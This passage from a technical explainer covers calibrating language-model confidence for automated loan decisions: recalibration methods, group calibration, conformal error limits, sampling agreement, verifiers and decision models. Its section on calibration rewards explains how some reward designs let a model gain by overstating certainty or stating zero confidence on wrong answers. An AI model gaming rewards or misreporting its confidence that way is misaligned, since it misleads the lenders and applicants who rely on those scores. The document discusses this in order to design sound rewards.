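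When cases are split into a fitting set and a test set, repeated runs of one file should stay in the same set, as should repeat applications from one customer. Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026) keep all answers to one prompt together in *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* because such answers often share mistakes.

A mapping usually looks better on the cases that produced it than on new ones, so the test cases should decide whether the lender adopts it. Dey and colleagues propose a rule that works like a series of bets. The lender starts with a capital of 1, which grows with each test case where the mapping has a smaller squared error than the raw score and shrinks with each case where it has a larger one. The final capital is

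$$E = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{s}\prod_{j}\left(1 - s\,\frac{D_j}{B}\right), \qquad s \in \{0.05,\ 0.1,\ 0.25,\ 0.5,\ 0.9\},$$

where $D_j$ is the change in squared error on case $j$, $B$ is an upper limit on the size of that change, and $s$ sets the size of the bets. If the mapping is no better than the raw score, the capital has at most a 5% chance of ending at 20 or more, so the lender adopts the mapping only if it gets there. With the proportions in the invented batch, that takes about 450 test cases, even though the mapping is a real improvement.

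Monitoring can start before any outcomes are known. If the share of files with a stated confidence of 0.95 rises from 80% to 95%, the model, the prompt or the applicants have changed, and the old mapping may no longer apply.

### Four kinds of mapping

Histogram binning sorts cases into groups of similar confidence and replaces each score with its group's observed accuracy. If $z_i$ is 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one, every score in group $B_m$ becomes

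$$\hat{c} = \frac{1}{|B_m|}\sum_{i \in B_m} z_i.$$

Stated confidence takes so few values that each common value can be its own group, which gives 0.85 and 0.60 in the invented batch. This works poorly for rare values. If the model stated 0.60 on only three files and was right on all of them, binning would turn 0.60 into 1, so the lender should merge rare values with their neighbours.

Isotonic regression chooses the groups itself. It finds the function $f$ that minimises the squared error, subject to the rule that a higher stated confidence never gets a lower probability:

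$$\min_{f}\ \sum_{i}\bigl(f(c_i) - z_i\bigr)^2 \quad \text{with } f(c) \le f(c') \text{ whenever } c < c'.$$

Suppose a model was right on 14 of 20 files (70%) where it stated 0.80 and on 24 of 40 (60%) where it stated 0.90. Isotonic regression pools the two groups and assigns both 38/60, or 63%. When accuracy already rises with stated confidence, as in the invented batch, isotonic regression gives the same result as binning by value.

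Platt scaling fits a smooth curve with two parameters:

$$\hat{c} = \sigma\bigl(a\,\text{logit}(c) + b\bigr), \qquad \text{logit}(c) = \ln\frac{c}{1-c}, \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

The logit is the log-odds of the stated confidence, and $\sigma$ turns log-odds back into a probability. Fitting finds the $a$ and $b$ that make the observed right and wrong decisions most probable. With only two stated values, the curve can match the observed accuracy at each exactly, and the invented batch gives $a = 0.63$ and $b = -0.13$. With more values, the common ones help determine the curve at the rare ones, so Platt scaling works well with small samples.

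Temperature scaling is the same formula with $b = 0$ and $a = 1/T$. On the invented batch, the best fit is $T = 1.71$, which maps 0.95 to 0.85 and 0.70 to 0.62. Temperature scaling became popular after *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) showed that it was surprisingly effective on image and document classifiers. But it can't move a confidence score across 0.5, because dividing log-odds by a positive number never changes their sign, so it fails when a model states more than 50% confidence but is wrong more often than right. That should be rare with approve-or-decline decisions, but it is common on hard questions.

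A stated confidence of 100% has infinite log-odds, so Platt and temperature scaling would leave it at 100% no matter how often those answers were wrong. This matters for a model like Gemini 3.1 Pro, which stated 100% for about two-thirds of its answers in Dai and Wang's test. The lender has to clip such scores before fitting, for example to 0.99 (log-odds of 4.6) or 0.999 (6.9). The limit affects the fitted curve, so the lender has to apply the same one to new cases. *Pinocchio* (2026) avoids the problem by fitting the logistic curve to the stated number instead of its log-odds. It also keeps the output of isotonic regression between 0.01 and 0.99, so that a few right answers can't produce a probability of 1. Binning handles a stated 100% like any other value.

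On the data used for fitting, replacing stated confidences of 0.95 and 0.70 with 0.85 and 0.60 gives the Brier score of 0.15 calculated earlier and leaves AUROC at 0.625.

Zhao and colleagues compared all four methods on the stated confidence of two small models. They fitted each mapping on half of the labelled answers and measured ECE on the other half:

| Model and questions | Raw | Histogram | Isotonic | Platt | Temperature |
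|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, PopQA | 0.568 | 0.147 | 0.075 | 0.008 | 0.302 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, NQOpen | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.057 | 0.036 | 0.245 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | 0.176 | 0.232 | 0.078 | 0.026 | 0.021 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, NQOpen | 0.555 | 0.033 | 0.054 | 0.016 | 0.304 |

An overconfident model with an ECE above 0.5 must be wrong more often than right, which explains why temperature scaling left large errors in three of the rows. Histogram binning made calibration worse in one row. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) warns that binning and isotonic regression tend to overfit small datasets because they have more parameters.

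In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) recalibrated the stated confidence of 11 small open models on two sets of multiple-choice questions, using 200 labelled cases for each model and question set. Platt scaling lowered ECE in 21 of the 22 combinations. For Gemma 3 1B on school science questions, ECE fell from 0.687 to 0.262 with temperature scaling and to 0.030 with Platt scaling. Isotonic regression lowered ECE about as much as Platt scaling, but it merged about 20 distinct confidence levels into 5 on average, which leaves fewer thresholds to choose from.

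When a model's stated confidence is already well calibrated, recalibration may add more noise than it removes. Platt scaling made only one combination worse, raising its ECE from 0.023 to 0.033. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026), isotonic regression lowered one model's ECE on six of seven datasets and raised it slightly on the seventh, where it had been only 0.014.

Lenders' conventional models can need recalibration too. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, built a credit model from 32,581 loan applications. It ranked borrowers by default risk very well, with an AUROC of 0.954, but its calibration error was 0.117, more than twice their own limit of 0.05. They name Platt scaling and isotonic regression as easy remedies but didn't apply them, so the error carries over into the risk band that the system shows to loan officers.

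### How many cases a lender needs

If a model is right on a share $a$ of $n$ cases with the same stated confidence, a rough 95% interval for its true accuracy extends $w$ on either side of $a$, where

$$w = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n = \frac{1.96^2\,a(1-a)}{w^2}.$$

This gives the earlier interval of 77% to 93% for the 80 decisions with a stated confidence of 0.95. Narrowing it to ±2 percentage points would take about 1,225 cases at that stated confidence. If the model states 0.95 on 80% of files, the lender needs about 1,530 labelled files in total.

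Whether 80 cases are enough depends on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, they show fairly clearly that the lender can automate these decisions. A threshold of 0.90 lies inside the interval, so 80 cases are too few to tell whether it can.

Smaller samples can still improve calibration on average. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) recalibrated token-probability scores on maths problems, and 50 labelled cases were enough to improve calibration substantially. The hardest problem set needed fewer cases than the easier ones, because a small sample from an easy set contains too few errors to show much about overconfidence. A lender whose model is right 98% of the time would expect only one error in 50 files. The lender could deliberately collect extra errors, but would then have to weight the cases back to their normal proportions. Otherwise,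 the recalibrated scores would understate the model's accuracy.

### What recalibration leaves unchanged

Recalibration can't separate cases that share one score. Dey and colleagues give the example of a model that states 0.9 on every answer and is right on 80% of them, with every error coming from a confusion of minutes with hours. Mapping 0.9 to 0.8 removes the calibration error, but the Brier score only falls from 0.17 to 0.16. Anyone who checked the units could identify every wrong answer, while the recalibrated score treats all the answers alike. In general, if $\hat{c}$ is the recalibrated score and $a(c)$ is the true accuracy at stated confidence $c$,

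$$\text{expected Brier score} = \text{noise} + \text{information hidden by the score} + \mathbb{E}\bigl[(\hat{c} - a(c))^2\bigr].$$

The noise is uncertainty that would remain even with everything in the file taken into account. A mapping can reduce only the last term. In Shen's results, for example, Qwen2.5-3B had an ECE of only 0.015 on the science questions after Platt scaling, but its AUROC was 0.554, so its confidence was still nearly useless for finding errors.

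A mapping can also stop working when the model or the cases change. Ma and colleagues fitted isotonic regression to Llama-3.1-8B's scores on hard maths problems and applied it to easier ones, which raised ECE by 0.19. Going from easy to hard lowered ECE by 0.21. Applying Qwen3-4B's mapping to Llama on the same easy problems raised ECE by 0.46. Shen applied confidence thresholds from the science questions to TruthfulQA, with a 20% limit on the error rate. With raw scores, all five models tested exceeded the limit by 1 to 31 percentage points.

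A lender should therefore repeat the test after any change to the model, prompt or schema, and when it starts lending to a new kind of customer. It can retest software changes quickly with a fixed set of labelled files, but it needs fresh cases to measure the effect of a change in applicants.

### Calibration within groups

A mapping can be right on average and still be wrong for every group of applicants. Suppose that, of the 80 decisions with a stated confidence of 0.95, 60 concern salaried applicants and 20 concern self-employed applicants. If 57 of the salaried decisions (95%) and 11 of the self-employed decisions (55%) are right, the recalibrated confidence of 0.85 is 10 percentage points too low for salaried applicants and 30 too high for self-employed ones.

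Calibration within groups requires the stated probability to match the observed frequency in each group $g$ separately:

$$P(Z = 1 \mid C = c,\ G = g) = c \quad \text{for every } c \text{ and } g \text{ that occur.}$$

Multicalibration extends this requirement to many groups that can overlap, such as self-employed applicants and applicants under 30. In the example, a separate mapping for each type of employment would lower the Brier score from 0.15 to 0.126. If an error costs £2,000, a review costs £200 and the threshold is 0.90, the single mapping sends all 100 files to review, which costs £20,000. With separate mappings, the lender could automate the 60 salaried files, with three errors (£6,000), and review the other 40 (£8,000), for a total of £14,000.

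These savings assume that the group accuracies are right, but an accuracy of 11 out of 20 has an interval of about 33% to 77%. The number of cases needed grows quickly as a lender adds characteristics. Two stated values, two types of employment and three age bands make 12 combinations, which would require nearly 15,000 cases at roughly 1,225 each. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026), which measures success by the ECE of the worst group, uses datasets of 11,079 to 447,998 cases for 10 to 18 groups.

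Methods that share information between groups need less data than a separate mapping for each group, but they can still fail on small datasets. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) compared group-wise and overall recalibration for models that grade other models' answers. One group-wise method had lower calibration error within groups than both overall methods in all 14 combinations of dataset and bias. Two other group-wise methods sometimes did no better than the overall methods, mostly on the two smallest datasets.

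The lender may also not know which groups to check. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) presents a method that searches for kinds of input on which a model is consistently overconfident or underconfident. Across 12 language models and four benchmarks, they often found overconfidence on some inputs and underconfidence on others in the same dataset, so the errors partly cancelled in the overall figures. Some combinations of model and dataset had much the same bias throughout, and a single mapping suits those better.

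### Recalibrating individual claims

A written loan assessment makes several claims, such as those about income, debts and job security, and a single confidence score doesn't identify which are doubtful. In *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, Abbasli, Wang and Toyoda (2026) used a model to split each response into short, checkable claims. They scored each claim by how often it recurred in other sampled responses, by a separate verification score, or by a weighted average of the two, then recalibrated the scores with temperature or Platt scaling.

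On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, claim-level scoring gave GPT-4o an ECE of 0.006, compared with 0.096 for temperature scaling of whole responses. But its Brier score (0.208 against 0.165) and AUROC (0.623 against 0.765) were both worse. The comparison is rough because claims and whole responses are different units, but the low ECE clearly didn't come from better separation of correct and incorrect claims. The best weighting for GPT-4o relied entirely on recurrence, so stated confidence played no part in this result. In the three smaller models that allow the same comparison, claim-level scoring had a higher ECE than temperature scaling.

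The method did much worse on TruthfulQA, which includes questions with false premises. GPT-4o's ECE was 0.412 with claim-level scoring and 0.118 with temperature scaling, and the three smaller models also did worse with claim-level scoring. A model that accepts a false premise tends to repeat it confidently across its claims. In lending, a model that mistakes annual income for monthly income could make several consistent, confident and wrong claims about affordability. Abbasli and colleagues recommend adding a check that doesn't depend on confidence, such as retrieving evidence. For a loan file, that means comparing each claim with the applicant's documents.

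### Conformal methods and limits on the error rate

Recalibration produces an estimate without a guarantee, whereas conformal methods use labelled cases to provide a guarantee for new ones, whatever model produced the scores. The best-known kind, conformal prediction, returns a set of answers that includes the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. For a loan application, the set could contain "approve", "decline" or both, and applications with both would go to a person. The 10% error allowance covers all applications, so if only half of them get a single answer, up to 20% of those answers could be wrong.

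Conformal risk control can address this by limiting the error rate among automated decisions directly. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, uses a version that works as follows:

1. The lender chooses a limit on the error rate, such as 20%, and an acceptable chance that the guarantee fails, such as 5%.
2. Starting with the highest confidence threshold, it counts the labelled cases that meet the threshold and the errors among them.
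3. It calculates an upper bound on the true error rate that allows for the size of the sample.
4. It lowers the threshold until the bound exceeds the limit, then uses the last threshold that passed. If none passed, a person reviews every file.

In the invented batch, the observed error rate at a stated confidence of 0.95 is 15%, but an exact 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 23%, so the lender can't certify a 20% limit. Certifying the 2.5% limit for automatic approvals in the earlier example would take at least 119 labelled cases at one fixed threshold, with no errors.

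Shen applied a similar test to the 22 combinations of model and question set. With a limit of 20%, only three passed. None passed at 10%, partly because each test had only 200 labelled cases.

Some limits are out of reach however much data the lender has. Let $\mu$ be the model's overall error rate, $\alpha$ the limit and $p$ the share of cases that the lender automates. Even in the best case, where every referred decision would have been wrong, the errors must satisfy $\mu \le \alpha p + (1-p)$. Rearranging gives

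$$1 - p \ \ge\ \frac{\mu - \alpha}{1 - \alpha}.$$

A model that is wrong 20% of the time therefore has to refer at least 11% of files to meet a 10% limit. That minimum assumes the confidence score identifies errors perfectly. In the invented batch, even the decisions with the higher score are wrong 15% of the time, so the lender would have to refer every file.

Kotte tested 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and error limit, using open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and limits of up to 20%. None of the scores was a stated confidence number. Between 51 and 80 combinations (7% to 11%) passed, depending on the type of upper bound. Extracting fields into JSON had an average error of 3% and passed without any referrals. Nothing passed on one set of open factual questions, where the average error was 80%. A valid record format doesn't make a task certifiable if the content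 is wrong too often.

The guarantee is also an average over all automated cases, so a 15% error rate could mean 5% for salaried applicants and 45% for self-employed ones. The guarantee depends on new cases coming from the same population as the labelled ones. When Kotte set thresholds on one dataset and used them on another, 14 of 16 tests exceeded a 10% limit. Adjusting the threshold as outcomes arrived didn't reduce the number of tests that exceeded it.

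Kotte also proves that if a system receives outcomes only for the cases it automates, and the population can change in any way, no procedure can both guarantee the limit and keep automating cases. A monitor that received the outcome of every case, including those it withheld, stayed within the limit in all 16 tests. A lender that relies on repayments lacks this feedback for the applicants it declines. Underwriters could supply it by marking the decision on every file as right or wrong, but that would remove most of the savings from automation.

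## Confidence from token probabilities, repeated answers, training and decision models

Recalibration can't separate files that share one score, so if a model states 0.95 on almost every file, the lender needs a different score. The lender could get one from the model's token probabilities, from repeated answers or from a second model that checks the record. It could also train the model to report better numbers, or use a decision model.

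### Token probabilities

Some services return the logarithm of each token's probability, along with a few of the likeliest alternatives. Suppose that at the decision field the log-probability is −0.22 for APPROVE and −1.71 for DENY, and that each is a single token. The probabilities are then $e^{-0.22} = 0.80$ and $e^{-1.71} = 0.18$, and the score for approval is

$$\frac{0.80}{0.80 + 0.18} = 0.82.$$

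This needs no extra call. The lender should also check how much probability falls outside the two options, since the division hides it.

Only the decision token matters for measuring confidence in the decision, because averaging over the whole response mostly measures how predictable the wording is. Bahuguna (2026) found this effect of averaging in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, which tested Qwen2.5-7B on hard science questions. Responses averaged 602 tokens. Average entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, was 0.2232 for the whole response and 0.2237 without the answer token. Entropy at the answer token averaged only 0.0536, but one token in 602 barely changes the whole-response average. In a JSON record, braces and field names would dilute the decision token's effect in the same way.

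Token probability has a more serious problem when the model reasons in writing before it decides. If $r$ is the reasoning, the model's overall probability of decision $d$ on file $x$ is

$$P(d \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(d \mid x, r).$$

A single response gives only $P(d \mid x, r)$ for the reasoning the model happened to write. Suppose that on a borderline file, 60% of the model's possible lines of reasoning recommend approval and 40% recommend denial. Once the reasoning recommends one of these, the matching answer, APPROVE or DENY, is almost certain to follow. Either answer could therefore have a recorded probability of 0.999, even though repeated responses would split about 60 to 40.

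Bahuguna's measurements fit this account. Qwen2.5-7B answered each question 64 times. Even when an answer differed from the model's most common answer to that question, the median gap in log-probability between it and the next option was at least 20.4, or odds of about 780 million to one. Across questions, the gap gave a little information about correctness, exceeding 10 for 82% of right answers and 76% of wrong ones. Among answers to the same question, it didn't detectably separate right from wrong. These results come from one small model.

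The same problem occurs with reasoning models. Kumaran found their final-answer probabilities so close to certainty that, on some question sets, he measured the probabilities 95% of the way through the reasoning instead. In *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026), confidence scores based on token probabilities were above 0.8 whether or not the answer was right, and became less well calibrated as the reasoning went on.

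Althoubi fitted a formula that uses six signals, including token probability, to predict whether an answer is correct. For Qwen3-8B, a higher token probability raised the predicted chance of a correct answer with reasoning off and lowered it with reasoning on. The weight on token probability didn't change sign in the 32-billion-parameter version, and it depends on the other five signals, so this doesn't prove that high token probability alone predicts errors. But a lender that turns reasoning on should test the token-probability score again.

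Many lenders can't get token probabilities at all. *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (Goh and Mueller, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models and some OpenAI and Google reasoning models don't expose them. A likely reason is that the probabilities carry more information than the chosen words, which makes it easier for a competitor to train a copy of the model.

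### Agreement across repeated answers

A lender can send the same file several times, with some randomness in the decoding, and count the answers. With $K$ runs and decisions $d_1, \dots, d_K$,

$$\text{agreement} = \max_{d}\ \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}[d_k = d].$$

If eight of ten runs approve, agreement is 0.8. Because the model generates new reasoning in each run, the share of approvals estimates $P(\text{approve} \mid x)$, the overall probability of approval, which a single response doesn't show. On the borderline file above, about six runs in ten would approve.

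The method works with any service but requires ten calls instead of one, and ten is a small sample. If a model approves a file 80% of the time, the share of approvals in ten runs has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2/10} = 0.13$.

More runs reduce this noise but don't reveal consistent errors. If the model misreads an income the same way in all ten runs and wrongly approves the file each time, agreement is 1.0, the same as for an easy file that it decides correctly.

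*Too Consistent to Detect* measured how much such errors matter with test sets whose wrong answers were either all self-consistent or all inconsistent. A detector based on how much sampled answers differed in meaning had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. In the Qwen and Llama families, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones.

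Newer models can also be consistently wrong. Bahuguna cites a 2026 study in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered about 90% of financial questions correctly. The study measured how consistent the answers were across rewordings of each question, and 60% of the errors scored at least 0.8.

Agreement is still one of the better signals for ranking answers. For the eight models Althoubi tested, a score based on the spread of eight answers had an average AUROC of 0.83 to 0.88. But high agreement doesn't mean high accuracy. When at least 75% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers to a question in Bahuguna's study agreed, the most common answer was right only 52.5% of the time. The lender therefore needs to recalibrate agreement, as it would the model's stated confidence.

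### Checking each field with a second call

A loan record may contain an income, a debt ratio and a decision. Agreement on the decision doesn't show which of the other fields is wrong. A lender can send the file, the schema and the finished record to a second model, the verifier, and ask it to score each field.

Goh and Mueller compared several ways to do this. A single call that scores every field takes little compute. A separate call for each field finds errors better, but a record with 50 fields then needs 50 calls. Their own method, CONSTRUCT, always makes five calls in parallel. Some calls rate the whole record and others rate each field. The rest list any doubtful fields and then rate the record. In these calls, the listed fields get a score of 0.1 and all other fields get 0.9.

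CONSTRUCT averages the scores for each field. To turn one call's scores for $n$ fields into a score for the record, it uses the harmonic mean:

$$S_{\text{record}} = \frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} 1/S_i}.$$

If a loan record has field scores of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.10, the ordinary average is 0.67 but the harmonic mean is 0.25. The lower figure is more useful because one wrong field makes the record wrong. CONSTRUCT then averages the harmonic mean with the scores for the whole record.

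The March 2026 study tested the methods on outputs from five models. This table gives the accuracy of two of them before any checking:

| Extraction task | GPT-5: fields right | GPT-5: records with no errors | Gemini 3 Pro: fields right | Gemini 3 Pro: records with no errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names and figures in financial news | 94.9% | 70.0% | 93.5% | 62.4% |
| Personal information | 97.9% | 46.0% | 97.9% | 44.0% |
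| Insurance claims | 76.7% | 30.0% | 77.5% | 30.0% |
| Facts about data tables | 95.6% | 76.0% | 96.4% | 77.0% |

The personal-information schema has 56 fields, so even with 97.9% accuracy per field, more than half of the records had at least one error. If errors were independent, only about 30% of the records would have no errors ($0.979^{56}$). The actual shares of error-free records are higher because errors tend to occur together.

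CONSTRUCT had the highest AUROC for detecting faulty records on every dataset and for all five models. It was also better at finding faulty fields than either a single call or one call per field. The verifier was GPT-4.1 mini, so a small model can help check a stronger one.

Both authors work for Cleanlab, the company that developed CONSTRUCT. They measured how well the scores rank errors, but not whether the scores are calibrated. Most of the tasks were extraction, where the verifier can compare a field with the text. The verifier could check an applicant's stated income in the same way, but to check a decision to approve the application, it would have to judge the whole application again.

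The verifier may also make the same mistake as the first model, though using a model from another family lowers this risk. *Too Consistent to Detect* reports that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Newer models' errors may be less independent. In the study of financial questions, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were consistently wrong on the same items 3.5 times as often as expected by chance.

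### Rewarding honest confidence

Developers often train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This reward ignores stated confidence, so the model has no reason to report it accurately. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes an alternative called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model writes an answer and a confidence $q$, and the reward adds a proper scoring rule to the mark for correctness. With the Brier score and $z = 1$ for a right answer,

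$$\text{reward} = z - (q - z)^2.$$

If the answer is right with probability $p$, the expected reward is

$$p - \bigl[p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\bigr] = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

For a given answer, the best report is $q = p$, which earns $p^2$. Since $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Not every penalty has this property. Suppose an answer has an 80% chance of being right. The table compares the squared error with the absolute error $|q - z|$:

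| Stated confidence | Expected reward, squared error | Expected reward, absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.640 | 0.48 |
| 0.95 | 0.618 | 0.57 |
| 1.00 | 0.600 | 0.60 |

Absolute error rewards a model for claiming certainty, while squared error gives it a slight incentive to report its confidence honestly. Stating 0.95 instead of an honest 0.80 raises the expected squared error by only about 0.02, so training may correct moderate overconfidence slowly.

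The correctness term is also necessary because, with the Brier score alone, a model could receive the maximum reward of zero by giving a wrong answer and stating 0% confidence in it. *RL-ARC* (2026) also combines the Brier score with a reward for correctness, and has the model state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer.

A lender with labelled cases may not need reinforcement learning. In *Narrow Decision Models*, Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026) designed a small model for tasks such as sorting court communications. They use the scoring rule directly as the training loss, which has the same optimum as reinforcement learning but less random variation during training. With either approach, the lender must be able to train the model, and it has loan outcomes only for the applicants it approved.

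### What training teaches a model about its own accuracy

A model trained to report its accuracy might learn to detect its errors, or it might learn how firmly it holds an answer. In September 2026, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, tested this with ten open models on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. They trained each model to predict, before answering, the probability that it would give to the correct option. They also calculated the consistency of its answers from its probabilities for the $M$ options:

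$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\ln M}, \qquad H = -\sum_{j=1}^{M} p_j \ln p_j.$$

Consistency is 0 if the options are equally likely and 1 if one option has all the probability. A model that puts 97% on one wrong option and 1% on each of the other three has a consistency of 0.88, but its accuracy on the question is 0.01.

Before training, the correlation between the models' stated confidence and their accuracy was 0.04. After training, it was 0.73 on topics left out of the training. Part of the gain may come from a change of format, because the trained models' confidence was read from their activations instead of written as a number.

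Whether the trained confidence more closely tracked accuracy or consistency depended on the questions. For Qwen3.5-9B on new medical topics, confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy, and it was far too high on many questions that the model reliably got wrong. On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, the correlation was 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy. The confidence of models trained on arithmetic tracked accuracy on arithmetic but consistency on science and medicine. Across individual questions, confidence moved closer to consistency as the questions became less similar to the training data.

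Yax and colleagues suggest that a model can learn to estimate how often it is right on familiar topics, much as an outside observer could, but that on unfamiliar topics its confidence can reflect only how concentrated its own answers are. They tested small models that answered without reasoning. If the pattern holds for loans, a lender that trains a model on personal loans and then uses it for business loans could get confidence scores that measure how consistent the model's answers are instead of how accurate they are, with no visible sign of the change.

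The choice of training cases also matters. Gemma 3 4B gave near-maximum confidence on almost every trivia question, and Cacioli tried to improve this in a preregistered experiment. The model answered each of 2,000 training questions ten times. Cacioli set a target confidence for each question based on how many of the ten answers were right, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten, then trained the model to write its most common answer with that confidence.

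The planned training set included only questions whose most common answer was right, to avoid teaching the model wrong answers. This left 1,107 questions, nearly all with high confidence targets, so the model had almost no examples of low confidence. On new questions, AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. Under the preregistered rules, this was a negative result and the study should stop.

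In an unplanned follow-up, Cacioli removed the filter and trained on all 2,000 questions. AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model trained on the same targets in random order scored 0.501, so learning the format can't explain the gain. But the trained model stated either 5% or 95% confidence on nearly every question. It was right on 22% of the answers it gave 5% confidence and 77% of those it gave 95%, so it still needed recalibration. Its accuracy also stayed low, at 49.7%, and its AUROC was only 0.616 on exam questions from outside the training set.

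The study reports an AUROC of 0.999 for the ten-sample score that supplied the targets. A lender couldn't calculate that score for a new application, because it counts right answers and so requires the answer key. The failed first attempt shows that the training files should include plenty that the model gets wrong.

### How decision models work

A decision model gives each permitted option a score $z_y$ and converts the scores into probabilities:

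$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_{y'} e^{z_{y'}}}.$$

A decision model can't return an option that isn't on the list. *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free* (2026) points out that this guarantee comes from how the model builds its output and doesn't show that the decision is good.

TypeSafe AI released Jev for early access on 15 September 2026. Jev answers multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions and gives ratings on a scale. *Typed Decision Models* (2026) lists a price of $0.042 per million input tokens, with no charge for output, and response times of 70 to 500 milliseconds, as measured by the company. TypeSafe calls its training method "reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions" but hasn't published the architecture, training data or reward.

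SII-Decision shows how to build a similar model from an open one. Duan and colleagues list the options with labels such as (A) and (B), and end the prompt with an opening bracket where the label should go. In one step, without generating any text, they read the model's probabilities for the next token and keep only those for valid labels. This is the same kind of forced choice that Tripathy and Buckmann used on mortgages, extended to as many as 255 options.

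The one-step answer comes before any reasoning, so it is often worse than the answer the model would reach if it reasoned first. The researchers therefore train it to match the model's own conclusions:

1. The model writes two separate lines of reasoning, $r_1$ and $r_2$, for each training question.
2. After each one, the researchers read its probabilities for the options.
3. They average the two sets of probabilities into a target $\bar q(y)$.
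4. They train the model to produce the target in one step, without reasoning, by minimising
$$-\sum_y \bar q(y)\,\ln p(y \mid x).$$

An additional penalty keeps the model close to its original one-step answers. Suppose one line of reasoning ends with a 0.99 probability of approval and the other with 0.05. The target is their average, 0.52, which reflects the disagreement even though each conclusion looks nearly certain. Over many questions, the one-step output should approach the overall probability $P(d \mid x)$, which a lender would otherwise have to estimate by calling the model repeatedly.

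The method uses no correct answers, so it can also reinforce errors the model makes consistently. The 27-billion-parameter version matched Jev on JEVal, with a median response time of about 0.11 seconds. Training lowered its accuracy on TruthfulQA, where the original model did poorly even with reasoning. The trained model recovered most of the benefit of reasoning on tasks such as recognising what a customer wants, but a quarter or less on hard science and professional questions.

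A single step also handles exact calculation poorly. On divisions chosen to fall near a rounding boundary, Jev's answer was within one of the correct whole number 97% of the time but exactly right only 44%. A lender with a 40% cut-off for debt payments should calculate the ratio in ordinary code and give the model the result.

Calibration may not carry over to a lender's own cases. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) reports that Jev's ECE in new domains ranged from 0.076 to 0.171. A small model trained for the task needed between 250 and 8,000 labelled cases to do about as well as Jev. Antunes and colleagues prefer training a small model because an organisation can run it on its own computers without sending its data elsewhere.

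### Wording and option order

A decision model reads both the name and the definition of each option, and the name can override the definition. In a comparison that Antunes and colleagues cite, swapping the words "yes" and "no" between their definitions changed about half of Jev's answers. A lender that gives "approve" a narrow definition, such as "approve subject to proof of income", should check that the model follows that definition.

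*TypedBench* (2026) found that rewording the same policy changed the strongest model's accuracy by 24 percentage points. The same model could also be overconfident on one question and underconfident on another, so each question needs its own recalibration. *Typed Decision Models* reports that, on one task, asking a separate yes-or-no question about each option and rescaling the answers gave much better calibration than asking a single multiple-choice question.

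The order of the options can also change the answer. In November 2026, *Maya a1* (Khan and L, 2026) tested Laya, an open decision model with 421 million parameters, on 951 questions with 3 to 12 options, showing each question with its options in several orders. Laya changed its answer at least once on 25.8% of all the questions and on 19.7% of those in English. Most of the changes came where its confidence was low. It changed 54% of its answers in the least confident third and 8% in the most confident third.

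Laya reads the options in sequence, so each one has a different position in the text. Khan and L tried several remedies:

| Version of Laya | Questions on which the answer changed |
|---|---|
| Original | 25.8% |
| Further training, options in a fixed order | 11.4% |
| Further training, options shuffled | 7.2% |
| Further training, options share one position and can't affect one another as the model reads them | 0.5% |

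The last version uses a layout that Laya's developers had written but not used in any published model. Antunes and colleagues build the same principle into their design, so option order can't affect the answer beyond rounding errors. By contrast, running the original model with the options in several orders and taking a vote raised accuracy only from 69.1% to 69.7% and took about four times as much computation.

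A language model wrote and checked the test questions, so they may be easier or less varied than real cases. None had only two options, but a lender can test approve-or-deny decisions by sending each file to the model twice, once with each option first. If the probability of approval is 0.90 with APPROVE first and 0.60 with DENY first, the average is 0.75, and the gap of 0.30 is a good reason to have a person review the file.

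### Comparing the methods

| Method | What the lender needs | Cost per file after the first decision | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | A field in the schema | A few tokens | Often takes a few high values, whether the answer is right or wrong |
| Token probability | A service that exposes it | None | Close to 1 once written reasoning has settled the answer |
| Agreement over ten answers | Any service | Nine more calls | Gives consistent errors a score of 1.0 |
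| Check of each field | A verifier, preferably from another model family | One call, five calls or one per field | The verifier may share the error |
| Trained confidence | Labelled cases and a model it can train | None | May measure consistency on unfamiliar cases |
| Decision model | Access to one, or an open model to adapt | One fast call, or none if it replaces the language model | Can depend on wording, option names and order, and gives no written reasons |

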